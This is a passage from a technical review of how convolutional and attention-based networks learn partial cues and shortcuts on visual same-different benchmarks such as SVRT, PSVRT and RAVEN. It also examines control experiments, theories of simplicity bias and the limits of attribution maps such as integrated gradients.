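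This is weaker evidence than the identical-shapes control, because changing the size affects more than the suspected pattern. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has four times as many pixels, and a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of each shape. These differences alone may explain why LeNet failed to learn from the larger images. Those images did contain something to learn, since boosting made no errors on problem 16 at that size. Fleuret and colleagues attribute boosting's success to the Fourier measurements, which reveal the mirror symmetry.

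A better control would draw the images at 128 × 128 pixels and then shrink them to 64 × 64. If LeNet scored 98% on these as well, its success would not depend on a flaw in how the program draws small shapes. Testing LeNet on an easy problem, such as problem 10, at the larger size would also help.

### Grouping problems by how networks learn them

Vaishnav and colleagues used accuracy more systematically. For each problem, they listed 15 accuracies, one for each combination of three ResNet depths and five training-set sizes. A clustering program started with each of the 23 problems in its own group, then repeatedly merged the two groups whose combination least increased the variation in accuracies within groups.

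The program had no information about the rules, but its two largest groups nearly matched the division between same-different and spatial-relation tasks. The exceptions suggest where a network may be solving a different task from the intended one. Problems 8 and 15 both involve comparing shapes, but the program grouped them with the spatial tasks. A good explanation for problem 8 is that networks can get most of the images right by checking whether the small shape is inside the large one.

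Problems 6 and 17 fell into the same-different group, even though LeNet and GoogLeNet had reached their scores on them without needing to compare shapes. These findings are compatible because accuracies show how many images and layers a network needs, which depends on more than whether it compares shapes. A network that ignores the outlines of four shapes may still need many examples to learn to check the distances among them.

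Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021) point out in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* that the number, size and distribution of the shapes also vary from problem to problem, so a low score may reflect more variable images instead of a harder rule. PSVRT, a set of images from 2018, avoids this by using the same images for two tasks. Each image contains patches of small black and white squares, and a network has to decide either whether the patches are identical or whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. Networks learned the arrangement much more readily than the identity of the patches, and differences between images can't explain that gap because both tasks used the same ones.

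PSVRT, however, has its own unintended cue. In their 2020 review, Stabinger and colleagues note that two different patches usually contain different numbers of black squares, so a network can often tell them apart by adding up pixel values. If each patch has 4 × 4 squares, each black or white with equal probability, two different patches have the same number of black squares about 14% of the time. A network that answered "same" whenever the totals matched would be right about every identical pair and 86% of the different ones, for an accuracy of 93%. Stabinger and colleagues recommend giving different patches equal numbers of black squares, which would reduce this strategy to chance level.

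Pixel totals may also help networks count. In *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues had networks pick the odd one out of four images, where guessing gives 25%. A vision transformer, a network built around self-attention, scored 99% when the odd image had a different number of objects but only 23% when it broke a rule about shape. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that networks solve the counting task with a shortcut such as adding up pixels. They didn't test this, but others could by drawing images with fewer objects but larger outlines, so that networks could no longer infer the number of objects from the total ink.

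### Do networks see a square in problem 15?

The clustering result for problem 15 is harder to explain. Vaishnav and colleagues conjecture that networks tell a square (four identical shapes) from a trapezoid (four different ones), but they report no test of this, and Fleuret and colleagues describe a square in both classes. The scores from 2016 are further evidence against the conjecture. GoogLeNet scored 100% on problem 10, where it had to tell a square from other arrangements of four shapes, but 50% on problem 15. LeNet scored 99% and 52%. Both networks should have scored higher on problem 15 if the shapes formed a square in one class and an obvious trapezoid in the other.

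There could still be a subtler difference. The drawing program might line up the shapes by the centres of their bounding boxes, but an irregular outline has most of its ink to one side of that centre. In four identical shapes, the ink is offset by the same amount in the same direction, so their centres of mass still form an exact square, whereas four different shapes are offset in different directions, which makes the square slightly crooked. A ResNet might detect that crookedness even though GoogLeNet did not.

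The identical-shapes control could test for any cue in the layout. Researchers would replace every shape in both classes of problem 15 with a copy of a single outline, keep the positions, and retrain the network. If it still scored well, the positions alone would be enough to tell the classes apart. To detect the crooked square, they would have to match each copy's centre of mass to that of the shape it replaced, since copies lined up by their surrounding rectangles would form an exact square again.

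They could also test the ResNet that has learned problem 15, without retraining it. One set of images would show four identical shapes in irregular positions, and another four different shapes whose centres of mass form an exact square. A network that compares shapes should classify the first set as "matching" and the second as "non-matching", while one that relies on the square arrangement should do the opposite.

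Edge directions may also provide a cue, one unrelated to layout. When Fleuret and colleagues gave boosting edge measurements in addition to pixel counts, its accuracy on problem 15 rose from 69% to 94%, even without the Fourier spectrum. Four copies of an outline repeat the same bends and slopes, so some edge directions are likely to be much more common than others. This imbalance partly evens out when the four outlines are different. A network could therefore respond to an uneven mixture of edge directions without comparing the shapes.

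To test whether a network relies on the mixture of edge directions, researchers could draw four different shapes from the same straight line segments, joining them in a different order each time without rotating them. Each outline still closes because reordering the segments doesn't change where the last one ends, and every shape has the same mixture of edge directions. Orders that make the outline cross itself would have to be left out. A network that relies on the mixture would classify these shapes as identical.

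Problem 15 may also be easy for a network that compares shapes, because the problem's six matching pairs give even an unreliable comparison several chances to find a match. Stabinger and colleagues read from a published graph that a ResNet-50 trained on only 100 images scored 86% on problem 15 and 59% on problem 1. Either a shortcut or the additional matches could produce that gap.

### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

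Researchers have found a similar flaw in RAVEN, a set of multiple-choice puzzles for testing abstract reasoning in networks. The answer options alone can reveal which one is correct. The puzzles are modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known type of intelligence test. The solver is meant to work out the rules that connect the images in a 3 × 3 grid and use them to choose the missing last image.

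Suppose a puzzle's correct answer is a large black triangle, and a program creates each wrong option by changing one property of that answer. The wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black square. Across all the options, most are large, most are black and most are triangles. Someone who combines the most common size, colour and shape will find the correct answer without looking at the grid.

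Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that RAVEN's answer options were biased and that other researchers repaired them in two new versions, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. All three versions use the same kinds of grids and rules and differ only in how the answer options are generated. CoPINet, a network designed for such puzzles, solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN, so its RAVEN score must have depended heavily on how the wrong options were made.

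Researchers can check for this kind of bias directly by hiding the grid. Barrett and colleagues did this in 2018 with PGM, another set of matrix puzzles, where each puzzle has eight options and guessing gives 12.5%. According to Stabinger and colleagues, a ResNet that saw only the options scored 22%, while a ResNet-50 that also saw the grid scored 42%. The 42% is less impressive compared with 22% than with 12.5%, but the gap between the two networks' scores shows that the ResNet-50 got something from the grid, which a comparison with guessing could not have shown.

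Puzzle designers can also make the wrong options more plausible from the start. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a set of visual analogies in which one row of images demonstrates a rule and the solver completes another row with different content. Some of the wrong options complete the second row according to a rule other than the one demonstrated. A network can't find the answer by choosing any option that makes the second row follow a rule, because several do.

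### From an available cue to the one a network uses

Hiding the grid or making all the shapes identical removes information that the intended rule requires. If a network trained on the altered images still scores well, the images contain another usable cue. But this test trains a new network, and the original one may not have learned to use that cue.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline made of straight lines or one with a gap. Shorter open lines surrounded the outline as distractors. The network scored 99.95%, but that score alone doesn't show that it had learned to follow the line all the way round.

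They then trained BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that bases its decision on separate patches of 33 × 33 pixels and so can't follow a long line. It still scored close to 90%. Its main clue was a short line segment with a loose end, which had to belong to an open outline because the distractors in the training images were made of longer segments.

Funke and colleagues checked whether ResNet-50 had used this clue too by testing both networks, without retraining, on images whose distractors also often contained short stretches. BagNet failed on them, but ResNet-50 remained accurate, so it can't have relied heavily on the same clue. However, ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance level when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, which suggests that it hadn't learned a general idea of closedness either.

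The same approach would strengthen the 2016 control. Researchers could take the GoogLeNet that scored 95% on the original problem 17 and test it, without retraining, on images with four identical shapes. If it still scored about 95%, it must have been ignoring whether the shapes matched. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the network might have been comparing shapes or might have done worse only because the images were unlike any in its training set.

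Images may contain a shortcut even when a network scores at chance level, because that score shows only that one network, trained in one way, did not learn to solve the task. GoogLeNet scored 50% on problems 15, 16 and 22, but boosting, which could not isolate a shape, had an error rate of about 3% or less on all three. This suggests that the problems can be solved without real comparison. Another network may still learn a cue from the same images, and its high score would then need the same checks.

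## Why do convolutional networks settle for partial comparisons?

Comparing two shapes is awkward for a convolutional network because the shapes can be anywhere in the image, while each early filter covers only a few pixels. To compare them fully, the network has to check every bend in one outline against the corresponding bend in the other, and no early filter covers both. Later layers combine information from the whole image, but they can compare the outlines only if earlier layers have kept enough detail about each.

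Simpler cues, such as total ink, don't have this problem. A network can count the black pixels in two neighbouring patches, add the counts and pass on one number, then repeat this over larger and larger areas. It can't merge two shapes this way, because it may still have to compare each of them with a third.

### Comparison as a non-local task

In 2021, Stabinger and colleagues made a formal argument about this difficulty. They imagined an image containing several square patches of black and white pixels, and the task of deciding whether at least half of the patches are identical. An encoder turns each patch into a symbol, using a different one for every possible pattern. Preprocessors combine the symbols two at a time, layer after layer, and a decision-maker works out the answer from the final layer's output.

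If each incoming symbol has *s* possible values, a preprocessor needs a separate output for every unordered pair, which makes *s*(*s* + 1)/2 outputs. The compression factor is the information going in divided by the information coming out:

*C* = 2 log₂ *s* / log₂(*s*(*s* + 1)/2)

A 3 × 3 patch has 512 possible patterns, so two patches carry 18 bits. The preprocessor still has to pass on just over 17 bits, because it can discard only the order of the two patches. Stabinger and colleagues define the locality of a task as the limit of *C* − 1 as the number of patches grows. It is 0 for this task and would be 1, their value for a perfectly local task, for the total ink, because doubling the area adds only about one bit to the count.

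This leaves nearly all the work to the network's last layers, but doesn't prove that they can't do it. Stabinger and colleagues estimated how large those layers would have to be to find identical patches by sorting. An image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and a network that could pick out the patches would need about 18 million parameters to sort them. If it couldn't pick them out and had to sort the contents of all 46,656 possible positions, their formula gives about 104 billion parameters (they print 65.3 billion, the result for 10 sorting layers instead of the 16 they specify). ResNet-50 has 23 million. But problem 1 contains only two shapes, and sorting isn't the only way to find a match, so a much smaller network may be enough.

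Their experiments measured how much training data networks need. Ordinary networks had to decide whether at least half of the numbers in a list of ten were the same. After training on 4,000 sorted lists, a network with 132 parameters was 99% accurate. With unsorted lists, the best network reached only 80% on new lists, although it fit the training lists perfectly. A recurrent network, which processes a list step by step, reached 92%.

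Stabinger and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether two of three 3 × 3 patches were identical. It needed about 3,000,000 images to reach 98% accuracy, but only about 500,000 when each patch had its own colour channel. They suspect that the network mainly memorised the images. It may have memorised small pieces, such as some of the 512 possible patch patterns, but it can't have memorised the images whole, because there are hundreds of billions of possible images with an identical pair.

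### Position, not pattern, strained small networks

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) introduced the idea of giving each object its own channel. They first trained nine convolutional networks on each SVRT problem, with a million images per problem. Same-different tasks were harder than spatial-relation tasks, and even the best network stayed near chance level on problem 20, which involves mirrored copies. The best and worst networks were less than ten percentage points apart on spatial-relation tasks, but deeper networks did significantly better on same-different tasks, so the networks might simply have been too small.

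To find out what made comparison hard, Kim and colleagues used PSVRT, which uses the same images for a same-different task and a horizontal-or-vertical task. They separately varied patch size, image size and the number of patches. For each setting, they trained a network with four convolutional layers from scratch ten times, on 20 million images each time.

The network learned the horizontal-or-vertical task immediately in every run. On the same-different task, its accuracy either jumped after a period at 50% or never rose. When the images were more than 60 pixels wide, accuracy stayed at 50% in over half of the runs. Networks with twice as many layers or filters were more accurate when they learned the task, but they failed to learn it more often.

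Larger patches did not cause this trouble. A 3 × 3 patch has 512 possible patterns and a 7 × 7 patch has about 563 trillion, so a network that memorised patterns should have struggled with the larger patches. Larger images, by contrast, allow more ways to place two patches relative to each other. For 4 × 4 patches, an image 30 pixels wide allows about 1,400 possible offsets, and one 180 pixels wide allows about 62,000.

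Kim and colleagues suggested that the network learns "subtraction templates", filters with a positive and a negative region. When identical patches lie in the two regions, their contributions cancel. A template works for any pattern but only for one offset between patches, so a network needs many of them. On this account, the network does compare patches, but only in the arrangements its templates cover.

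The comparison may be incomplete in another way. If a template only adds up the pixels in each region, two different patches with equal totals also cancel. This happens for about 18% of pairs of different 3 × 3 patches but only about 8% of pairs of different 7 × 7 patches, so a network that compared totals would find larger patches easier. Kim and colleagues inferred the templates from how well the networks learned, so their results don't show how much of each patch the networks compared.

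Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network, which other researchers had designed for questions about how objects relate. It takes the features that a convolutional network has computed at each position, applies the same small network to every pair of positions and adds up the results. In one test, each image showed two items from a set of 12 combinations of shape and colour, and the researchers left one combination out of training at a time. The network reached about 90% on the training images but stayed at chance level on the left-out combination, although it had seen both the shape and the colour in other combinations. With only 11 combinations in training, it could do well on the training images by learning each matching pair separately.

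Like the convolutional networks, the relation network struggled with larger images on PSVRT, and at 180 pixels it failed in all ten runs. It pairs positions rather than objects, and the features at one position may cover half a patch, two patches or only background.

Finally, Kim and colleagues separated the objects for the network. They turned each image into two, each containing one patch at its original position, and gave these to two copies of the same convolutional network, whose outputs both went to a classifier. This version learned the task within 5 million images at every image size. Comparing the patches was easy once they had been separated, so the main difficulty seems to have been finding and separating them.

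### Deeper networks fit the same problems

Kim and colleagues described a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations" in networks without feedback. But Messina, Amato and colleagues (*Solving the Same-Different Task with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021) trained larger networks from scratch on four of the hardest problems, with 400,000 images for each. Most of the newer designs succeeded. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with zero-shot transfer scores in the last two columns.

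| Network | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 20 | Problem 21 | Trained on 1, tested on 5 | Trained on 21, tested on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 56.5 | 96.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| CorNet-S | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
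| DenseNet-201 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 94.3 | 97.5 | 56.2 | 97.4 |

Depth alone doesn't explain the success, since VGG-19 has one more layer than ResNet-18. VGG-19 rose to 93.8% on problem 1 when Messina and colleagues enlarged the images and added batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training. AlexNet rose from 50% to 80.1% when they changed only the scaling of the pixel values. ResNet-18 scored 98.9% even without its residual connections. Some of the earlier chance-level scores may therefore reflect a failure to start learning more than a limit on what the network could compute.

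Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs, to above 90% accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems with only 28,000 images per problem. When they started from random weights, accuracy fell more on same-different tasks than on spatial ones. Kim and colleagues had shown that separating the objects makes the task easy. Funke and colleagues pointed out that a sufficient mechanism isn't always necessary, so a network may be able to do the task without separating the objects.

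These results refuted the claim that convolutional networks cannot fit same-different tasks, but did not show which rule the networks had learned. After training on problem 1, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 differ by one point on that problem but by 28 points on problem 5. Occasional mistakes about single pairs can't explain ResNet-18's 56.5% on problem 5. Even if all its errors on problem 1 were false matches, the formula for independent mistakes would predict about 95%.

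The last column contains a clearer sign of partial comparison. In problem 21, the matching shape is a moved, resized and rotated copy, whereas in problem 20 it is a mirror image. Rotating an irregular outline can't turn it into its mirror image, so a network that strictly applied the intended rule of problem 21 would reject the mirrored copies and score 50% on problem 20. ResNet-18 scored 96.0%, so it accepted at least 92% of the mirrored copies. All four networks with transfer scores did better on problem 20 after training on problem 21 than after training on problem 20 itself.

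The networks must have relied largely on properties that mirroring doesn't change, such as how jagged or elongated an outline is. These were enough in training because the non-matching shapes in problem 21 are unrelated outlines, never mirrored copies. Stabinger and colleagues make a similar objection to the SVRT as a whole. Two random outlines usually differ enough that a rough comparison can tell them apart.

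### Why the loss accepts a partial rule

If a partial rule labels every training image correctly, the loss can be just as low with that rule as with the intended one. For a task with two classes, the usual loss for one image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Once a partial rule works, the network also has little left to learn from. The error signal from each image, measured at the network's output, is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. An image classified correctly with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a fiftieth as much as it did when the network was guessing. Training may continue for millions more images and hardly change the rule.

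Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the choice between rules as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Let *K* be the number of bits needed to describe a rule, and *D* the average number of extra bits per image needed to make up for its imperfect predictions. With *N* training images, the cost to minimise is

*K* + *ND*

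A complex but more accurate rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

*N* > (*K*_complex − *K*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex)

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule requiring two matching pairs takes 12,000 more bits to describe than a rule requiring one. In problem 5 both rules are perfect, so the intended two-pair rule saves no bits per image, and no number of images would give it the shorter total description. If 2% of the images were non-matching AABC images, with one matching pair and two unmatched shapes, the one-pair rule would need about 0.12 extra bits per image. The intended rule would then have the shorter total description after about 98,000 images. If AABC images made up a quarter of the set, about 17,000 images would be enough.

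Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, and the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In some experiments, a watermark at the edge of the image was a better clue but harder to learn. The theory predicted the training-set sizes at which networks would switch from one clue to another. These predictions correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks actually switched, although they switched gradually.

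This supports the theory for recognising digits, but applying it to same-different tasks needs care. Marty and colleagues estimate *K* from how quickly a network learns a rule, so a "simple" rule is one that this kind of network learns quickly, whatever the reason. Their competing rules also use separate features, whereas a network that can detect one matching pair can use the same comparison to find a second. The intended rule in problem 5 may therefore be only slightly more complex than the one-pair rule, but as long as the one-pair rule makes no errors, even slight extra complexity brings no gain in accuracy.

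Other work on recognition shows how much the exceptions matter. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then tested classifiers on images where the texture did not match. When they trained only a final classifier on fixed image features, its accuracy was 56.9% if the texture had matched at chance level in training, 44.9% if it had matched 75% of the time and 11.4% if it had always matched. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%, when the remaining exceptions were removed. Problem 5 also has no exceptions to its one-pair rule.

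Training first on images with an uninformative texture didn't protect a network for long. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks this way, accuracy on the conflicting images was 30.5%. It fell to 4.7% after a single pass through images with a highly predictive texture, and to zero after 48 passes. The problem isn't confined to convolutional networks. In a simpler test with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network scored 5.6% on conflicting images and a small vision transformer scored 3.8%.

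### Why simple cues come first

A network often learns an easy cue before a harder one has had much effect. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), Li, Gai and Zhang trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour early and the digit later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the networks' reliance on colour, while adding noise to the images increased it.

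Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that separates the classes without error. By that definition, the presence of a single matching pair is also a core feature of problem 5.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), a study of texture classification, discusses the two main explanations for the early preference. The first is that, in a one-layer network, different training images push the weights for a simple feature in the same direction, so the pushes add up, whereas the pushes for a complex feature vary from image to image and partly cancel. The second is that many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones. Training methods that don't follow gradients also tend to find simple rules, which is some evidence for the second explanation over the first.

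Refinetti and colleagues described the order more exactly in 2023. According to *Position* (2026), they found that networks first learn differences between the average images of the classes, then differences in how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. In PSVRT, black and white squares are equally likely, so both classes have the same average image and a network can't learn sameness at the first stage. This may help explain the long period at 50%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the average image doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements either, and networks learned those immediately. *Position* also warns that networks may prefer patterns that are common in the data rather than simple ones, though many common patterns are also simple.

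A network's answers may not show everything it has learned. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks and combinations of several networks did no better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined this task and found that the networks do learn features of the photograph. A network whose answers follow the one-pair rule might likewise contain information about the second pair.

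The shortcut may not be in any one part of the network either. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained networks to recognise objects, birds and hair colour, and exposed different groups of layers to images with a misleading cue. No single group accounted for all of the resulting errors. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing information about the object.

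### A study of sameness itself

All of these 2025 and 2026 experiments tested whether networks could recognise a digit, texture, object or attribute, not whether they could compare two things. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) tested same-different tasks directly in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. They varied how much a network's internal features change during training, which they call its richness. In a "lazy" network, the features stay close to their random starting values, while in a "rich" one they adapt to the task.

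In their theory, a rich network trained on only five different items should be about 97% accurate on new ones, while the number of training items a lazy network needs may grow with the square of the item's size. Their simulations agreed with both predictions. On PSVRT, rich networks learned from fewer patterns and remained perfectly accurate as the images grew, while lazy ones got worse. But the richest network did worst when the task was to tell whether two photographs showed the same kind of object.

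These networks were not convolutional, and the PSVRT images lacked much of the difficulty that Kim and colleagues had found. Tong and Pehlevan placed the patches in the cells of a grid, so an image three cells wide allowed only 36 pairs of positions. In Kim and colleagues' 60-pixel images, each patch could be in any of 3,249 positions. The results show that how a network trains affects whether it learns sameness, but not that a rich convolutional network would cope with arbitrary positions.

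Tong and Pehlevan also built a solution by hand from four artificial neurons. If *A* and *B* are the totals of the numbers describing the two items, its output is

|*A* + *B*| − *ρ*|*A* − *B*|

where *ρ* is a positive constant and a positive output means "same". For identical items the second term vanishes. For different items, a large *ρ* usually makes the output negative, and with *ρ* = 10 the answer is right about 94% of the time.

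This solution is a partial comparison because it uses only the totals. It works on items made of random real numbers, whose totals almost never match by chance, but it would classify some different PSVRT patches as identical. A trained network has many more neurons, and each can weight the parts of an item differently, so the network can compare far more than the total. Testing rich networks on pairs of different patches with equal totals would show whether they compare more than the totals.

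## What can attention and attribution maps show?

Researchers use attention and attribution maps to look for the parts of an image that led to a network's answer. Some networks have an attention step, which computes weights that strengthen some features and weaken others. Attribution is a separate calculation that researchers run after the network has answered, to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced the output. It also works on networks without attention, such as a plain ResNet-50.

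Attention weights are a poor substitute for attribution because an input can affect the answer by other routes, such as a recurrent memory, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan explained in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). When Vaishnav and Serre write that GAMR "attends" to only some of the shapes on certain problems, their evidence is attribution maps, not the model's attention weights.

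### How GAMR works

GAMR has four parts:

- **Encoder:** A convolutional network turns a 128 × 128 image into an 8 × 8 grid, with 128 features at each of the 64 positions.
- **Controller:** A recurrent network produces a query of 128 numbers at each of four steps. GAMR adds the query to the features at every position, normalises the result and sums it to get one weight per position. It then adds up the features of all 64 positions, multiplied by these weights, to get a single list of 128 numbers.
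- **Memory:** GAMR stores the list from each step. A filtered sum of the stored lists goes back to the controller and influences the next query.
- **Relation module:** A small network processes the stored lists two at a time and adds up the results. A final layer combines this total with the controller's last output and gives the answer.

GAMR's four stored lists make 16 ordered pairs, counting each list with itself, while a relation network that pairs all 64 positions has to process 4,096. With 1,000 training images per problem, GAMR was 11.1% more accurate on same-different tasks, in relative terms, than a version with self-attention, and 35.6% more accurate than a version without attention or memory. On spatial-relation tasks, the gains were 4.5% and 10.4%. Guided attention therefore helps GAMR learn from few images, but these gains don't show which rule it learns.

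GAMR's design doesn't force it to store one shape per step, so a large weight at the position of one shape doesn't mean that GAMR stores information about that shape alone. The weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. Going by the layers that Vaishnav and Serre list, each of the 64 positions can also receive information from the entire image, because the encoder has 22 layers of 3 × 3 filters and halves the resolution four times.

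### How the attribution methods work

Vaishnav and Serre made their maps with three gradient-based methods. The simplest, saliency, uses the gradient of the class score *S* with respect to each pixel, ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. This is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed that the gradient, the rate at which a network's output changes with each pixel, can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

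Gradients describe only tiny changes. If a network is already so certain that no small change affects its output, even a decisive pixel has a gradient of about zero. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method compares the image *x* with a baseline *x*′, usually a black image, and averages the gradient over the blends between them:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

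Here *F* is the network's output, and *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In practice, a computer adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points between the two. The pixel scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), so the method divides the whole change in output among the pixels.

A two-pixel image can show how this works. Black is 0 and white is 1, the baseline is all black, and both pixels in the image are white. A network that detects whether both pixels are white could compute *x*₁*x*₂. The gradient for the first pixel is *x*₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the image, so it averages ½. The table compares this network with two others that also output 1 for this image.

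| Rule | Output *F* | Integrated gradients for each pixel | Output if one pixel turns black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels are white | *x*₁*x*₂ | ½ | 0 |
| At least one pixel is white | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ | ½ | 1 |
| The pixels are the same | 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ | 0 | 0 |

The rules "both" and "at least one" produce identical maps, although turning one pixel black changes the answer only under "both". The rule "the same" produces an empty map, even though changing either pixel alone reverses the answer. The map is empty because two black pixels also match, so the baseline output is also 1 and there is no change to divide between the pixels.

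Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input for which the network's output is close to zero. A black image usually meets this condition for a network that recognises objects. It may not for a same-different network, which has never had to classify an image without shapes.

### What do GAMR's maps show?

Vaishnav and Serre base their claim of a shortcut on problem 5 on maps that highlight only one of the two matching pairs. They report that GAMR compares only two of the three shapes on problem 22 before deciding. They also suspect that a GAMR trained on problem 23 uses a partial cue on problem 8, probably checking only whether one shape is inside the other and ignoring whether the two match.

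Vaishnav and Serre present GAMR as the better reasoner, and it beat ResNet-50 on most of their transfer tests. If they have read the maps correctly, though, GAMR also relies on partial cues. That isn't surprising for problem 22, because comparing any two of the shapes is enough to solve it.

Problem 5 requires more work, even with a shortcut. Vaishnav and Serre say that GAMR stops searching a non-matching image as soon as it finds a region where two shapes differ. That can't be its whole procedure, because only two of the six pairs in an AABB image match. A network that classified each image by comparing one random pair would recognise only a third of the matching images, for an accuracy of 67%. To do better, GAMR must compare several pairs or have some way of choosing which pair to compare.

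It is also unclear whether one highlighted pair means that GAMR uses the one-pair rule. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure the strength of the evidence for each matching pair. A network that requires both pairs might compute min(*x*₁, *x*₂), because the weaker evidence decides whether both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that for *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit for this function's output to *x*₁. A network that uses the one-pair rule might compute max(*x*₁, *x*₂) instead, and all the credit would go to *x*₂.

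In both cases, the map highlights one pair and leaves the other dark, but the dark pair affects the output only for the minimum. Setting *x*₂ to zero reduces the minimum from 1 to 0, whereas setting *x*₁ to zero leaves the maximum at 3. GAMR's maps for problem 5 therefore fit the one-pair rule, but they could also come from a network that needs both pairs.

The Shapley–Shubik method divides the credit for the minimum differently, giving each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet certain mathematical conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under four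 other sets of conditions. These proofs concern how to divide the credit, and don't make it possible to work out a network's rule from the result.

Vaishnav and Serre took the GAMR trained on problem 5 and tested it on problem 15. The maps highlighted all four identical shapes, which they interpret as counting. However, both pixels also get credit under the rule "at least one pixel is white", so influence from all four shapes doesn't show that GAMR counted them. They also report that a GAMR trained on problem 22 can't solve problem 7, and they say this is because it compares only two shapes. But a network that had learned to require all the shapes to be identical would also fail, because no image in problem 7 meets that condition.

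### Do ResNet-50's maps fit the one-pair rule?

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, made integrated-gradients maps for ResNet-50, GAMR and five other networks on four tasks about sameness, including the ordinary same-different task with two shapes. In all four tasks, ResNet-50's maps spread over the whole canvas, with some concentration on the shapes, whereas GAMR's maps mainly highlighted the shapes.

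These maps can't show whether ResNet-50 checks only one of several pairs on problem 5 or 22, because Puebla and Bowers tested neither problem. Their task has only two shapes, so checking one pair is the intended rule. A network that responded to repetition across the whole image might well produce a diffuse map, but so might one that compares the shapes. A small mark in an empty area could look like part of a shape and disrupt the comparison, so the empty area would also have some influence on the network's output.

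Puebla and Bowers drew the maps on a logarithmic scale with a lower limit of 0.0001, which also makes weak influence look stronger. If the strongest pixel has a value of 1, a pixel with a value of 0.01 appears at half brightness. Suppose 500 pixels near the outlines of a 128 × 128 image have a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0.01. The background would look half as bright as the outlines, although it would account for only about a quarter of the total value.

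Their black baseline is another problem, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel as black as the baseline always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues warned that a map made by such multiplication would never highlight a black ball on a white background. If the outlines in these images had exactly the baseline's value, only the white pixels around them could have nonzero scores. This would affect all seven networks, so it doesn't explain why ResNet-50's maps were more diffuse than GAMR's.

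A map that highlights the shapes also doesn't show that a network compares them. In another task, the networks had to judge whether two pairs of shapes had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. ResNet-50 learned this task, while RViT and SA-RN stayed at chance level. Yet ResNet-50's maps were diffuse, and those of RViT and SA-RN concentrated more on the shapes, although SA-RN's also included some background.

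### How reliable are the maps?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

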